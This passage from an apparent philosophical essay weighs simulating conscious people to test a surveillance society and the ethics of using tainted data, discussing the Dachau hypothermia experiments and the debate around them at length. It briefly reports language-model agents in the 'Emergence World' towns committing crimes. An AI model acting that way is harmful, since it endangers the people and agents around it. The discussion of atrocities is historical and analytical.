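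If he is right, planners who fill the surveillance society with Vulcans would not make anyone miserable, but they would still deceive a million moral patients about the world they live in, give them no way to leave, and perhaps kill them when the fifty years are over. This is much better than a simulation full of despair, and someone who objects mainly to suffering could accept it. But it would still be wrong to someone who objects to using people as a means, because the Vulcans have their own aims and never agreed to serve the planners' aims.

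### Stopping at the first warning

The planners could also run the full simulation but stop it as soon as something seemed to be going wrong, for example when the inhabitants' mood had fallen for three years in a row or when one in twenty had stopped leaving the house.

The towns in *Emergence World* give some reason to think that early signs are informative. Akkil and colleagues found that crime counts in the five towns had clearly diverged within the first week, and that each town's general outcome was more or less fixed by then. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone in the Grok town had already died.

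In the town with a mixture of models, which ran for the full fifteen days, crime rose quickly at first and then levelled off. An observer who stopped the run during the rise would have recorded a society out of control and missed the later change. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain each other. But seven of the ten agents died during the run, so there were also fewer left to commit crimes.

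In the surveillance society, an early rise in misery might only mean that people were still getting used to being watched. The planners would also never find out how bad things would get, so they couldn't tell a society that would leave people slightly lonely from one that would drive them to suicide.

Stopping early prevents a lot of suffering, but even a small rise in false alarms can outweigh that benefit. In the earlier example, ten runs of fifty years contained 0.15 billion person-years of severe suffering. At the same rate, ten runs of five years would contain 0.015 billion, or 0.135 billion fewer. Nine proposals in ten are sound, and abandoning a sound society by mistake means losing 20 billion person-years of good life. If stopping early makes false alarms one percentage point more common, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18 billion person-years of good life, which is more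 than the 0.135 billion person-years of suffering prevented.

Investigating further after a warning would reduce that loss, but the planners would still have to decide what to do with a million simulated people. In a passage that Nexon quotes, Banks's narrator calls switching off such people genocide. To avoid that, the planners could end the surveillance, restore people's memories and keep the simulation running.

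By doing so, they would learn whether people recover once the surveillance stops. *PAVE* notes that earlier studies of authority among language-model agents never withdrew enforcement partway through a run to see whether the agents started obeying the rules again. But the planners still wouldn't know whether the society would have recovered by itself, and someone who wanted to adopt it could claim that it would have.

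### What full simulation adds

Suppose the planners have combined all these substitutes into a method that harms no one. To justify simulating conscious people as well, they have to show that the extra suffering would produce extra knowledge. They can use the earlier sum to quantify this.

With the same figures as before, a substitute that catches half of the bad societies and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the sound ones gains:

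0.1 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.14 billion person-years

A full simulation that catches 70 per cent gains 0.34 billion. But the planners already gain 0.14 billion from the substitute without harming anyone, so the full simulation adds only 0.20 billion. Its ten runs cause 0.15 billion of suffering, which leaves the planners just 0.05 billion ahead, compared with 0.19 billion if they had no substitute.

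| Share of bad societies that full simulation catches | Gain from its warnings (billion person-years) | Added to the substitute's gain | Left after the suffering in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 65% | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

If the full simulation detects 60 per cent of bad societies, it still finds more of them than the substitute does. But the planners shouldn't run it, because it would cause 0.15 billion person-years of severe suffering to prevent 0.10 billion.

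False alarms also reduce the substitute's value. If it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of sound societies instead of 2, following its warnings would lose 0.04 billion person-years, so the planners would do better to ignore it. The full simulation would then be worth as much as if there were no substitute. Language-model agents that make every society under surveillance turn out like *Nineteen Eighty-Four* could be useless as a substitute, even if they caught most of the bad societies.

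If the chosen way of life lasts long enough, even a small gain in accuracy outweighs the suffering in ten runs. But the full simulation is more accurate only if it detects failing societies that the substitute misses. If both use the same mistaken assumption about how people react to losing a memory, they will miss the same societies, and the full simulation will add nothing.

The planners could instead run the full simulation only on proposals the substitute flags, and abandon a proposal only if both methods flag it. The substitute would flag 6.8 per cent of proposals, with bad societies making up 5 percentage points and sound ones 1.8. If the two methods' mistakes are unrelated, the planners would reject 35 per cent of bad societies and almost no sound ones. The gain is about 0.34 billion person-years, as much as from running the full simulation on every proposal, while the average suffering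 per proposal falls from 0.15 billion to about 0.01 billion.

On these figures, this is by far the best use of a full simulation, but it is also the hardest to defend to the people inside, because the planners would know in advance that about three-quarters of the societies they simulated in full would be bad.

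## Using results that were obtained by wronging people

The planners would have less reason to simulate the surveillance society if someone else had already done it. Suppose they find fifty years of records on a million simulated people in the earlier government's archive. The officials who ran the simulation may have known that those people could suffer, or they may have sincerely believed they were unconscious programs. The planners can't undo whatever happened, and they may be able to learn what they want to know from the records.

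If the simulated people were conscious, the record is tainted data, meaning results that researchers obtained by wronging the people they studied. Doctors have argued for decades about whether anyone may use such data. They most often discuss the experiments in which German scientists froze prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp.

### The freezing experiments at Dachau

During the Second World War, German airmen who came down in the North Sea often died of cold, some after a boat had picked them up. The air force wanted to know how long a man could survive in the water and how to warm him afterwards. In *Nazi Hypothermia Research*, the physiologist Robert Pozos describes how scientists in Munich first studied this in animals. They found that guinea pigs did better if warmed quickly, which a Russian scientist had already reported in 1894. By 1942 German doctors had adopted rapid warming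 as the best treatment.

The experiments on prisoners began that August. Sigmund Rascher, a physician backed by Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ran them until October with two trained researchers, Holzlöhner and Finke, and then continued alone until the following May. They put prisoners into a tank of water between 2.3 and 12 °C, some in flying suits and some naked, and recorded their temperature, heartbeat, blood and urine. Prisoners began to lose consciousness when their body temperature reached 31 °C, and they died at around 25 °C.

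The researchers tried to revive others with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, blankets and massage. Rascher also forced naked women prisoners to lie against the frozen men and in some cases to have sex with them. Hot baths worked best. The researchers also found that body temperature keeps falling for a while after someone leaves the water, which explained the deaths on rescue boats. Holzlöhner told a colleague he was impressed by how readily the prisoners obeyed, but Pozos points out that they would have died at once if they had protested.

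Nobody knows how many people went through this. Leo Alexander, the American army doctor who analysed the captured records, reported 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Walter Neff, who worked for Rascher, said that 80 to 90 of the 280 to 300 subjects died. In *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?*, the bioethicist Arthur Caplan (2021) repeats an estimate of 300 to 400 prisoners that Pozos gave him, and puts the deaths at about 80.

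Historians have since traced many victims of Nazi research by name. In *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism*, Weindling, von Villiez and colleagues (2016) confirmed 15,754 victims across all the experiments, including 383 who died during the procedures. They also found that researchers sometimes used the same person twice. Father Leon Michałowski, for example, went through a malaria experiment in August 1942 and a freezing experiment in October.

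### Pozos, Moe and Berger

In the 1980s Pozos ran a hypothermia laboratory at the University of Minnesota. According to NOVA's *Holocaust on Trial*, he had put hundreds of volunteers in ice water but never let anyone's temperature fall below 35 °C. The Dachau researchers had let their victims cool to 26.5 °C, so their data covered temperatures that Pozos could not study. He planned to publish Alexander's report with his own comments on how doctors might use it. According to Cohen's *The Ethics Of Using Medical Data From Nazi Experiments*, Arnold Relman, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, refused to print it.

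Pozos also asked Caplan for his opinion in 1988, and the two organised a conference that several camp survivors attended. By then other scientists had been citing the data for forty years in research on cold water and on cooling patients for heart surgery.

The journalist Kristine Moe had already raised the question in 1984, in an article called "Should the Nazi Research Data Be Cited?" She interviewed John Hayward, a Canadian biologist who had used Rascher's figures to estimate how long survival suits would protect people in freezing water. He told her he did not want to use the data, but that "there is no other and will be no other in an ethical world". Moe concluded that scientists should use the data only if it was clearly sound, they had no alternative source, and they acknowledged the horror of how it was obtained.

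Most of this argument rested on the assumption that the data were worth having. In *Nazi Science* (1990), the surgeon Robert Berger reviewed the Dachau project and found critical shortcomings in its content and credibility. For example, according to Cohen, Rascher told Himmler that people took between 53 and 100 minutes to die, but Alexander found that Rascher's own laboratory record gave 80 minutes to five or six hours. In *Ethics in scientific communication* (1994), Berger called the data worthless and complained that scientists had endorsed them for almost fifty years without checking them, often, it seems, by citing each other instead of the original report.

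Pozos disagreed, replying that Holzlöhner and Finke were competent and that Germany was fighting for its existence and needed accurate results. The second argument is weak, since needing accurate results does not guarantee getting them, and Rascher had strong reasons to please Himmler. Pozos's appeal to later research is stronger. The cooling curves of the prisoners who survived matched those of American airmen rescued from cold water. In 1994 a team that rejected the Dachau results as unusable tested volunteers and found, as the Dachau experiments had, that another person's body heat is a poor way to warm someone.

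But these checks cover only mild cooling, which scientists could have studied without the Dachau data. The figures on how people die of cold exist nowhere else, and nobody can check them without killing people. Pozos himself thought the Dachau researchers could have learned most of what they reported by cooling air force volunteers by two or three degrees.

The planners would have the same difficulty with the archive. They could compare its first few years with what volunteers report about living under cameras, and agreement would be mildly encouraging. But they would want the archive for its account of people who grew up in the surveillance society, and they have no volunteers who grew up that way. They would also need to know who wrote the record and why, because a government that wanted to introduce total surveillance might have adjusted the simulation until it gave a favourable result.

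The ethicist Lynn Gillam (2015), in *Is it ethical to use data from Nazi medical experiments?*, says it is tempting to avoid deciding whether to use the results of cruel experiments by dismissing the results as useless. Berger's advice to check the science first is sensible, and would have prevented much of the argument about Dachau. But the archive might pass the check, so the planners still need to know what they would do with a reliable record.

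### Lives the data could save

The simplest argument for using tainted data is that the victims have already suffered, and refusing to learn from their suffering helps none of them. Cohen imagines a doctor who murders a patient to obtain his heart. Another patient will die without the heart, and Cohen thinks withholding it would be tantamount to murder. *The ‘Ethical’ COVID-19 Vaccine is the One that Preserves Lives* likewise argues that people are permitted, and even required, to benefit from past unethical research when the benefits are valuable enough.

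*AMA Code of Medical Ethics’ Opinions* (Schweikart and Chaet, 2021) describes a real case in which a surgeon preparing to operate on a patient with unbearable nerve pain consulted an anatomical atlas drawn from the bodies of people the Nazis had executed. No other maps of those nerves were as good, and the operation left the patient free of pain for the first time in years.

The benefit is rarely so obvious. In the late 1980s, scientists working for the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know how phosgene, a poisonous gas used to make plastics and pesticides, would affect people living near factories. Consultants suggested using the results of an experiment in which a Nazi doctor had exposed 52 French prisoners to the gas and killed four of them. Twenty-two of the agency's scientists signed a letter of protest, and its head, Lee Thomas, decided not to use the data. Cohen thinks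 this was a mistake because lives were at risk, but he admits nobody knew whether the data would have changed the estimate based on animals.

Unlike a heart for transplant, which either fits a patient or does not, a result may be false, and a false result can do harm. The argument that using such results saves lives is therefore only as strong as the evidence that they are correct.

Unlike a dying patient, the planners can also stay safe without help, by not adopting the surveillance society. The archive is most valuable to them if they already want to adopt that society and need to know whether that would be a terrible mistake. In that case, refusing to read the archive would put billions of people at risk because of a wrong that has already happened, and the planners would find it hard to justify their refusal to those people.

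### Complicity after the fact

Opponents reply that people who profit from a crime can share in it. In *Indignity of Nazi data* (2024), Farahani and Janhonen discuss two forms of complicity from a list by Thomas Aquinas. A researcher who uses Nazi data may flatter the people who collected it by treating their work as a contribution to science. She may also be complicit through silence if she does not denounce their methods.

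Farahani and Janhonen add that people can be nearer to a crime or further from it. Catholic teaching, for example, treats research on cell lines from aborted foetuses as cooperation in evil, but the Vatican has accepted that people may take a vaccine from such research because they are remote enough from the original act. By the same reasoning, a patient whose doctor uses the Dachau figures has not cooperated with the Nazis, but a scientist who deliberately uses those figures for a new study is closer to the crime.

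Someone who judges acts by their effects will find this puzzling, since nothing the scientist does now can have helped Rascher. But helping wrongdoers after a crime can have effects of its own. After the war, the American government brought over German scientists who may have taken part in lethal experiments and gave them positions of authority. The scientists gained from what they had done, and others could see that.

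The planners should therefore ask who would benefit if they read the archive. The officials who ran the simulation have been dead for two centuries, so the planners can't reward them. If the government's successors offered to sell the record, buying it would be much worse than just reading it, because the successors would profit from the suffering of a million people. The planners would also be more implicated in the wrong if their own civilisation had encouraged the simulation, or had ignored it while someone else ran it.

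If the officials didn't know that anyone was suffering, reading the record wouldn't condone anyone's cruelty, and there might be nobody to denounce. But the simulated people would have suffered just as much, so any argument against using the record that is based on what happened to them would be just as strong.

The planners may not know how badly the simulated people suffered until they read the archive, which may be the only evidence of what happened. At Dachau, people who knew nothing about the data could learn what had happened from witnesses and survivors. If life in the simulation was pleasant, the record is much less tainted than the planners feared, but somebody has to read it to find out. The planners could appoint a few people to do this and forbid them to report anything about the society until they had established how its inhabitants fared, but how the inhabitants fared is also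 the main result.

### Encouraging the next experiment

Citations are one of the few rewards scientists receive for their research. Some opponents of using Nazi data argue that if journals refuse to cite cruel experiments, ambitious researchers will have less reason to perform them. Cohen doubts that such a refusal would deter many people. Most of the Nazi doctors were dead or retired when the debate began, and a scientist who acts under orders or for money may not care about citations. Cohen thinks it might deter someone who wants to advance science or their own career.

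Farahani and Janhonen describe a broader version of the argument. If scientists routinely use such data, their successors may conclude that evil is acceptable whenever the results are useful. People might also lose confidence in science, and the total harm could outweigh the good the data did. So even someone who cares only about consequences could support a rule against using tainted data, while admitting that the rule will sometimes lead to deaths.

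The argument that refusing to use such results discourages people from producing them is stronger for simulations than for medicine. Someone repeating the Dachau experiments would need prisoners, guards, a laboratory and a government willing to protect everyone involved, and would leave bodies and witnesses behind. Repeating a simulation might take only a copy of the program and enough computing power, and the victims could not escape to tell anyone. The police would be unlikely to catch the people responsible, so refusing to use their results might be one of the few ways to discourage them.

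On the figures used earlier, following the warnings from a set of ten runs gained 0.34 billion person-years, and the runs could contain 0.15 billion person-years of severe suffering. If the archive is equally accurate, the planners can have the whole gain without causing any of the suffering. But if other governments see this and start running their own simulations in the hope that someone will find a use for them, and nobody learns anything useful, two extra sets could cause 0.30 billion person-years of severe suffering. That is almost as much as the planners gained, and a third set would bring the total to 0.45 billion, which is more than the gain.

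Using old data could also prevent new experiments. According to a letter in *The Scientist*, Alan Nixon defended using results from the camps partly because it might make other experiments unnecessary. If the planners lock the archive away, a less patient government might rerun the simulation to get the same answer, and it would have less excuse to do so if the archive were public.

Which effect is larger depends on what people think the planners will do next. The planners could announce that they will use only records made before a certain date. Nobody would then get credit for running a new simulation. For this to work, the planners would need a way to tell how old a record is, because anyone could backdate a new one. They would also have to keep to the rule even when somebody offered them a later record about a society they were desperate to understand.

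Refusing to use such results would do little to deter people who want them for themselves. A tyrant who simulates a revolt to learn how to crush it does not need others to cite his results. A refusal also would not stop people who sincerely believe that their programs feel nothing, although they might check more carefully if they knew that others would reject their results if the programs turned out to contain victims.

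Some people would also take permission to read the archive as permission to add to it. The planners might find that the record stops just before the first generation's grandchildren grow up, or leaves out how people felt after erasing a memory. Running the simulation for another ten years would put a million people through ten more years for the planners' benefit, even though it would seem a small step. Every objection to making people suffer for others' knowledge would apply, and the planners couldn't excuse this new suffering by saying it had already happened.

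### The dead and those who speak for them

In 1991 the ethicist Stephen Post argued that because the Nazi experiments were so appallingly unethical, using their results is unethical too, at least on the face of it. His objection rests more on a feeling that using the results would insult the victims again than on an argument about consequences.

A survivor named Vigorito was three and a half when she and her twin sister arrived at Auschwitz. The Nazi doctor Josef Mengele kept them in a wooden cage for a year, scraped the bone of one of Vigorito's legs without anaesthetic, and killed her sister with repeated injections in the spine. Cohen reports that Vigorito found the word "data" sterile and said that she herself was the real data. She seems to object that the word makes it easy to forget that the numbers describe a person.

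Others think using the results could honour the dead. Efraim Zuroff of the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, suggested that researchers could dedicate their work to the victims' memory. Howard Spiro, a doctor at Yale, replied that nobody honours the dead by learning from experiments on them. Pozos mentions that a small number of Dachau survivors thought it could be acceptable to use the data.

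Farahani and Janhonen reject the idea that useful results give the victims' lives meaning. That idea implies that the worth of those lives depends on what other people got out of them, which is close to what the experimenters believed. Supporters of using the archive should avoid this argument too. Reading about a woman who spent thirty years in despair would already be bad, and the planners would make it worse by telling themselves that her despair had been worthwhile.

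They also describe a proposal by the philosopher Quinn, who connects dignity with control over one's own life. The Nazi experimenters took almost all control from their victims, and Quinn thinks that the victims, or relatives and others acting for them, should now control the data. This explains why survivors' opinions matter even if the survivors know nothing about hypothermia, and it gives people who disagree about the data a procedure for deciding. Caplan notes that people paid particular attention to survivors' views in 1989 and have referred to them less often as survivors have died.

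The inhabitants of the archive may have no relatives or descendants outside it. If the officials deleted everyone at the end of the fifty years, no one is left to object. The planners could appoint someone to represent the inhabitants, as a court appoints a guardian for a child, but that person would have to guess what people from a very different society would have wanted.

Reading the archive could also wrong these people, almost regardless of how the planners use the results. The inhabitants spent their lives under observation, and the planners would be observing them again. A complete record would include memories people chose to erase. A man who erased the memory of an assault presumably did not want strangers to study it two hundred years later. Some inhabitants might have been used to being observed and seen nothing wrong with it, but the planners could not assume that they all felt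 that way. The planners could at least begin with totals and averages, and open an individual's record only with good reason.

### Use with conditions

Between banning tainted data and treating them like any other data, many people accept use with conditions. The American Medical Association's Code of Medical Ethics says that data from experiments like those of the Nazis "should virtually never be published". Schweikart and Chaet explain that it allows rare exceptions if the data meet three conditions:

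- Rigorous scientific analysis has shown that they are valid.
- No other data of the kind exist.
- People would certainly die without the knowledge.

A doctor who uses data from unethical research must say so, describe what was wrong with the research, give compelling reasons for using the data, and pay respect to the victims.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. The best way to validate a result is to obtain it again by other means, but if someone can do that ethically, the old data are no longer the only data available. The Dachau figures for mild cooling fail the second condition, and those for lethal cooling probably fail the first. The atlas does better because surgeons can check its drawings against the nerves of any patient they operate on.

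The archive would probably fail the third condition, since it isn't certain that anyone would die if the planners left it closed and chose a different way of life. They might relax that condition because so many people could be affected, but Caplan's experience suggests some caution. In 2021 he still described an exception he had argued for thirty years earlier, that people could use immorally acquired information if there was no other way to save lives or prevent intense suffering. He rejected, however, appeals to national security, which German doctors had made at Nuremberg and others had since made to defend torture. The planners could easily appeal to the future of civilisation in the same way.

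Gillam also thinks it might be ethical to use the data if doing so could lead to some good and scientists cited the data openly and condemned how they were obtained. Caplan particularly worries that people will forget where tainted results came from. Once scientists have cited a finding often enough, it becomes ordinary knowledge, and readers no longer learn that people died in the research. He also wants scientists to consider whether to call what happened at Dachau an experiment or torture. He thinks that expert scientists carried out the freezing experiments, and that pretending otherwise would hide the fact that respectable researchers can do horrific things.

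Condemning the research takes little effort, though, and may become a formality. Cohen accepts condemnation as a condition of using data to save lives, but also sees a touch of hypocrisy in condemning a method while benefiting from it. In a case study called *Nazi Data*, an imaginary scientist is unsure whether to cite the Dachau figures with an explicit condemnation. Even rejecting the data can seem disrespectful. In a letter headed *Nazi science* (1991), a reader complained that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had refused to publish the Nazi results and then published them at length in Berger's article so that he could discredit them.

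Farahani and Janhonen propose an institute under UNESCO that would keep a register of valuable data from unethical research. A board including doctors, ethicists and representatives of the victims would approve each use, and only for research on serious illness that promised a minimum gain in healthy years of life. Scientists would mark every reference to the data, leave out the names of the original researchers, and help pay for the institute's work. Leaving out the names would prevent the perpetrators from getting credit, but it could make it harder for readers to check who produced the data and whether they were trustworthy.

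A public register makes sense for hypothermia data, since knowing how cold water kills people poses little danger. A register of simulated dystopias would be riskier, because a tyrant could learn from it. If the planners kept the details secret for that reason, outsiders could not judge whether the results were reliable.

Researchers might do better to treat the archive only as a source of ideas, which they could test on volunteers, citing the new study as evidence. They should still say where an idea came from, so that the archive's influence on what they chose to test isn't hidden. If no volunteer study could test the idea, they would be back to relying on the archive as evidence.

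### A record that can be run again

A scientist who doubts a result normally repeats the experiment. At Dachau, according to the Bavarian history institute Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte, Rascher killed more people after the official programme ended so that he could use their autopsies to confirm what he had said at a scientific conference and to support a thesis. Reading his earlier report today at least does not require freezing anyone else.

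For a simulation, the difference between reading and repeating is less obvious, because both may start from the same file. No file from Dachau could put Father Michałowski back in the tank, but a simulation's archive may contain saved states as well as a log of what happened. A saved state is a complete copy of the simulation at one moment, including everyone's mind, and a computer can continue the simulation from it. No one in the copy feels anything while it is only stored, but if the simulated people were conscious the first time, they will be conscious again when someone runs it.

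| What the planners do with the archive | What the simulated people would go through |
| --- | --- |
| Read the log | Nothing new, though the planners invade their privacy |
| Recalculate a few seconds to check the log | Those few seconds again |
| Run the simulation again from its first saved state | Up to fifty years again, for a million people |
| Change one feature and run it again | Up to fifty years of a life that may be better or worse |
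| Continue from the last saved state | Whatever happens next |

The planners could have good scientific reasons to choose the third or fourth of these. They could repeat the simulation exactly to check whether the log is genuine, because a forged log would not match. Repeating it without memory editing would help them find the cause of the misery. But the inhabitants would have to live through either repetition, and it would be no easier for them because they would not remember the first time. A researcher who thought of this as checking a file could put the same woman through the same bereavement a thousand times.

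The planners would repeat much less experience if they checked only part of the log. If the archive holds a saved state for every second, they can pick seconds at random, calculate what should have happened next, and compare the answer with the log. If someone has falsified 1 per cent of the log, checking 299 random seconds would give the planners a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one. For a million people, this would repeat about nine and a half person-years of experience, compared with up to fifty million for a complete repetition. If the log also records everything that each person saw and heard, the planners could check one second of one person's life at a time, and all 299 checks would repeat less than five minutes of experience.

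This would catch a careless forger but not a clever one. An official who wanted a cheerful result could have paused the simulation in the thirtieth year, raised everyone's mood, and then let it run without further changes. Only one second of the log, out of nearly 1.6 billion, would be false, and the planners' 299 checks would have about a one in five million chance of finding it. The checks also wouldn't show whether the simulation resembled a real society.

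In some archives, nobody could read the results without rerunning the simulation. A full log of a million minds would take up an enormous amount of space, so an official might have kept only the program, the first saved state, and a list of any random numbers used. A computer can regenerate everything from these. The planners would then have to make the history happen again to read it, so they could no longer defend using the results by arguing that the suffering is already over.

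When people who run simulations choose what to save, they also decide whether anyone can later learn from the simulations without harming anyone. A detailed log makes repeating a simulation less tempting, but a saved state makes repeating it easier. A civilisation that permitted any such research could require researchers to keep the log and lock up the saved states. Destroying the states might not be harmless, because if a saved person still has a claim to go on living, deleting the last copy of her could be a kind of killing.

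The planners could also consult the inhabitants, which nobody can do with the dead of Dachau. They could continue the simulation from its last saved state, end the surveillance, tell the inhabitants what had happened, and let them decide what to do with their records. This would follow Quinn's proposal more closely than any committee could. It would also give the inhabitants some of the life the officials had taken from them, if the planners were prepared to look after a million people for as long as they wanted to live.

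Waking them would carry its own risks. They would learn that their world had been an experiment and that two centuries had passed outside it. Some might refuse permission after others had given it, which would be a problem when a record belongs to both, as the record of a marriage does. The planners would also have to tell each person what the record contained before she could give informed consent, so someone who had erased her memory of the worst year of her life would learn about it again.
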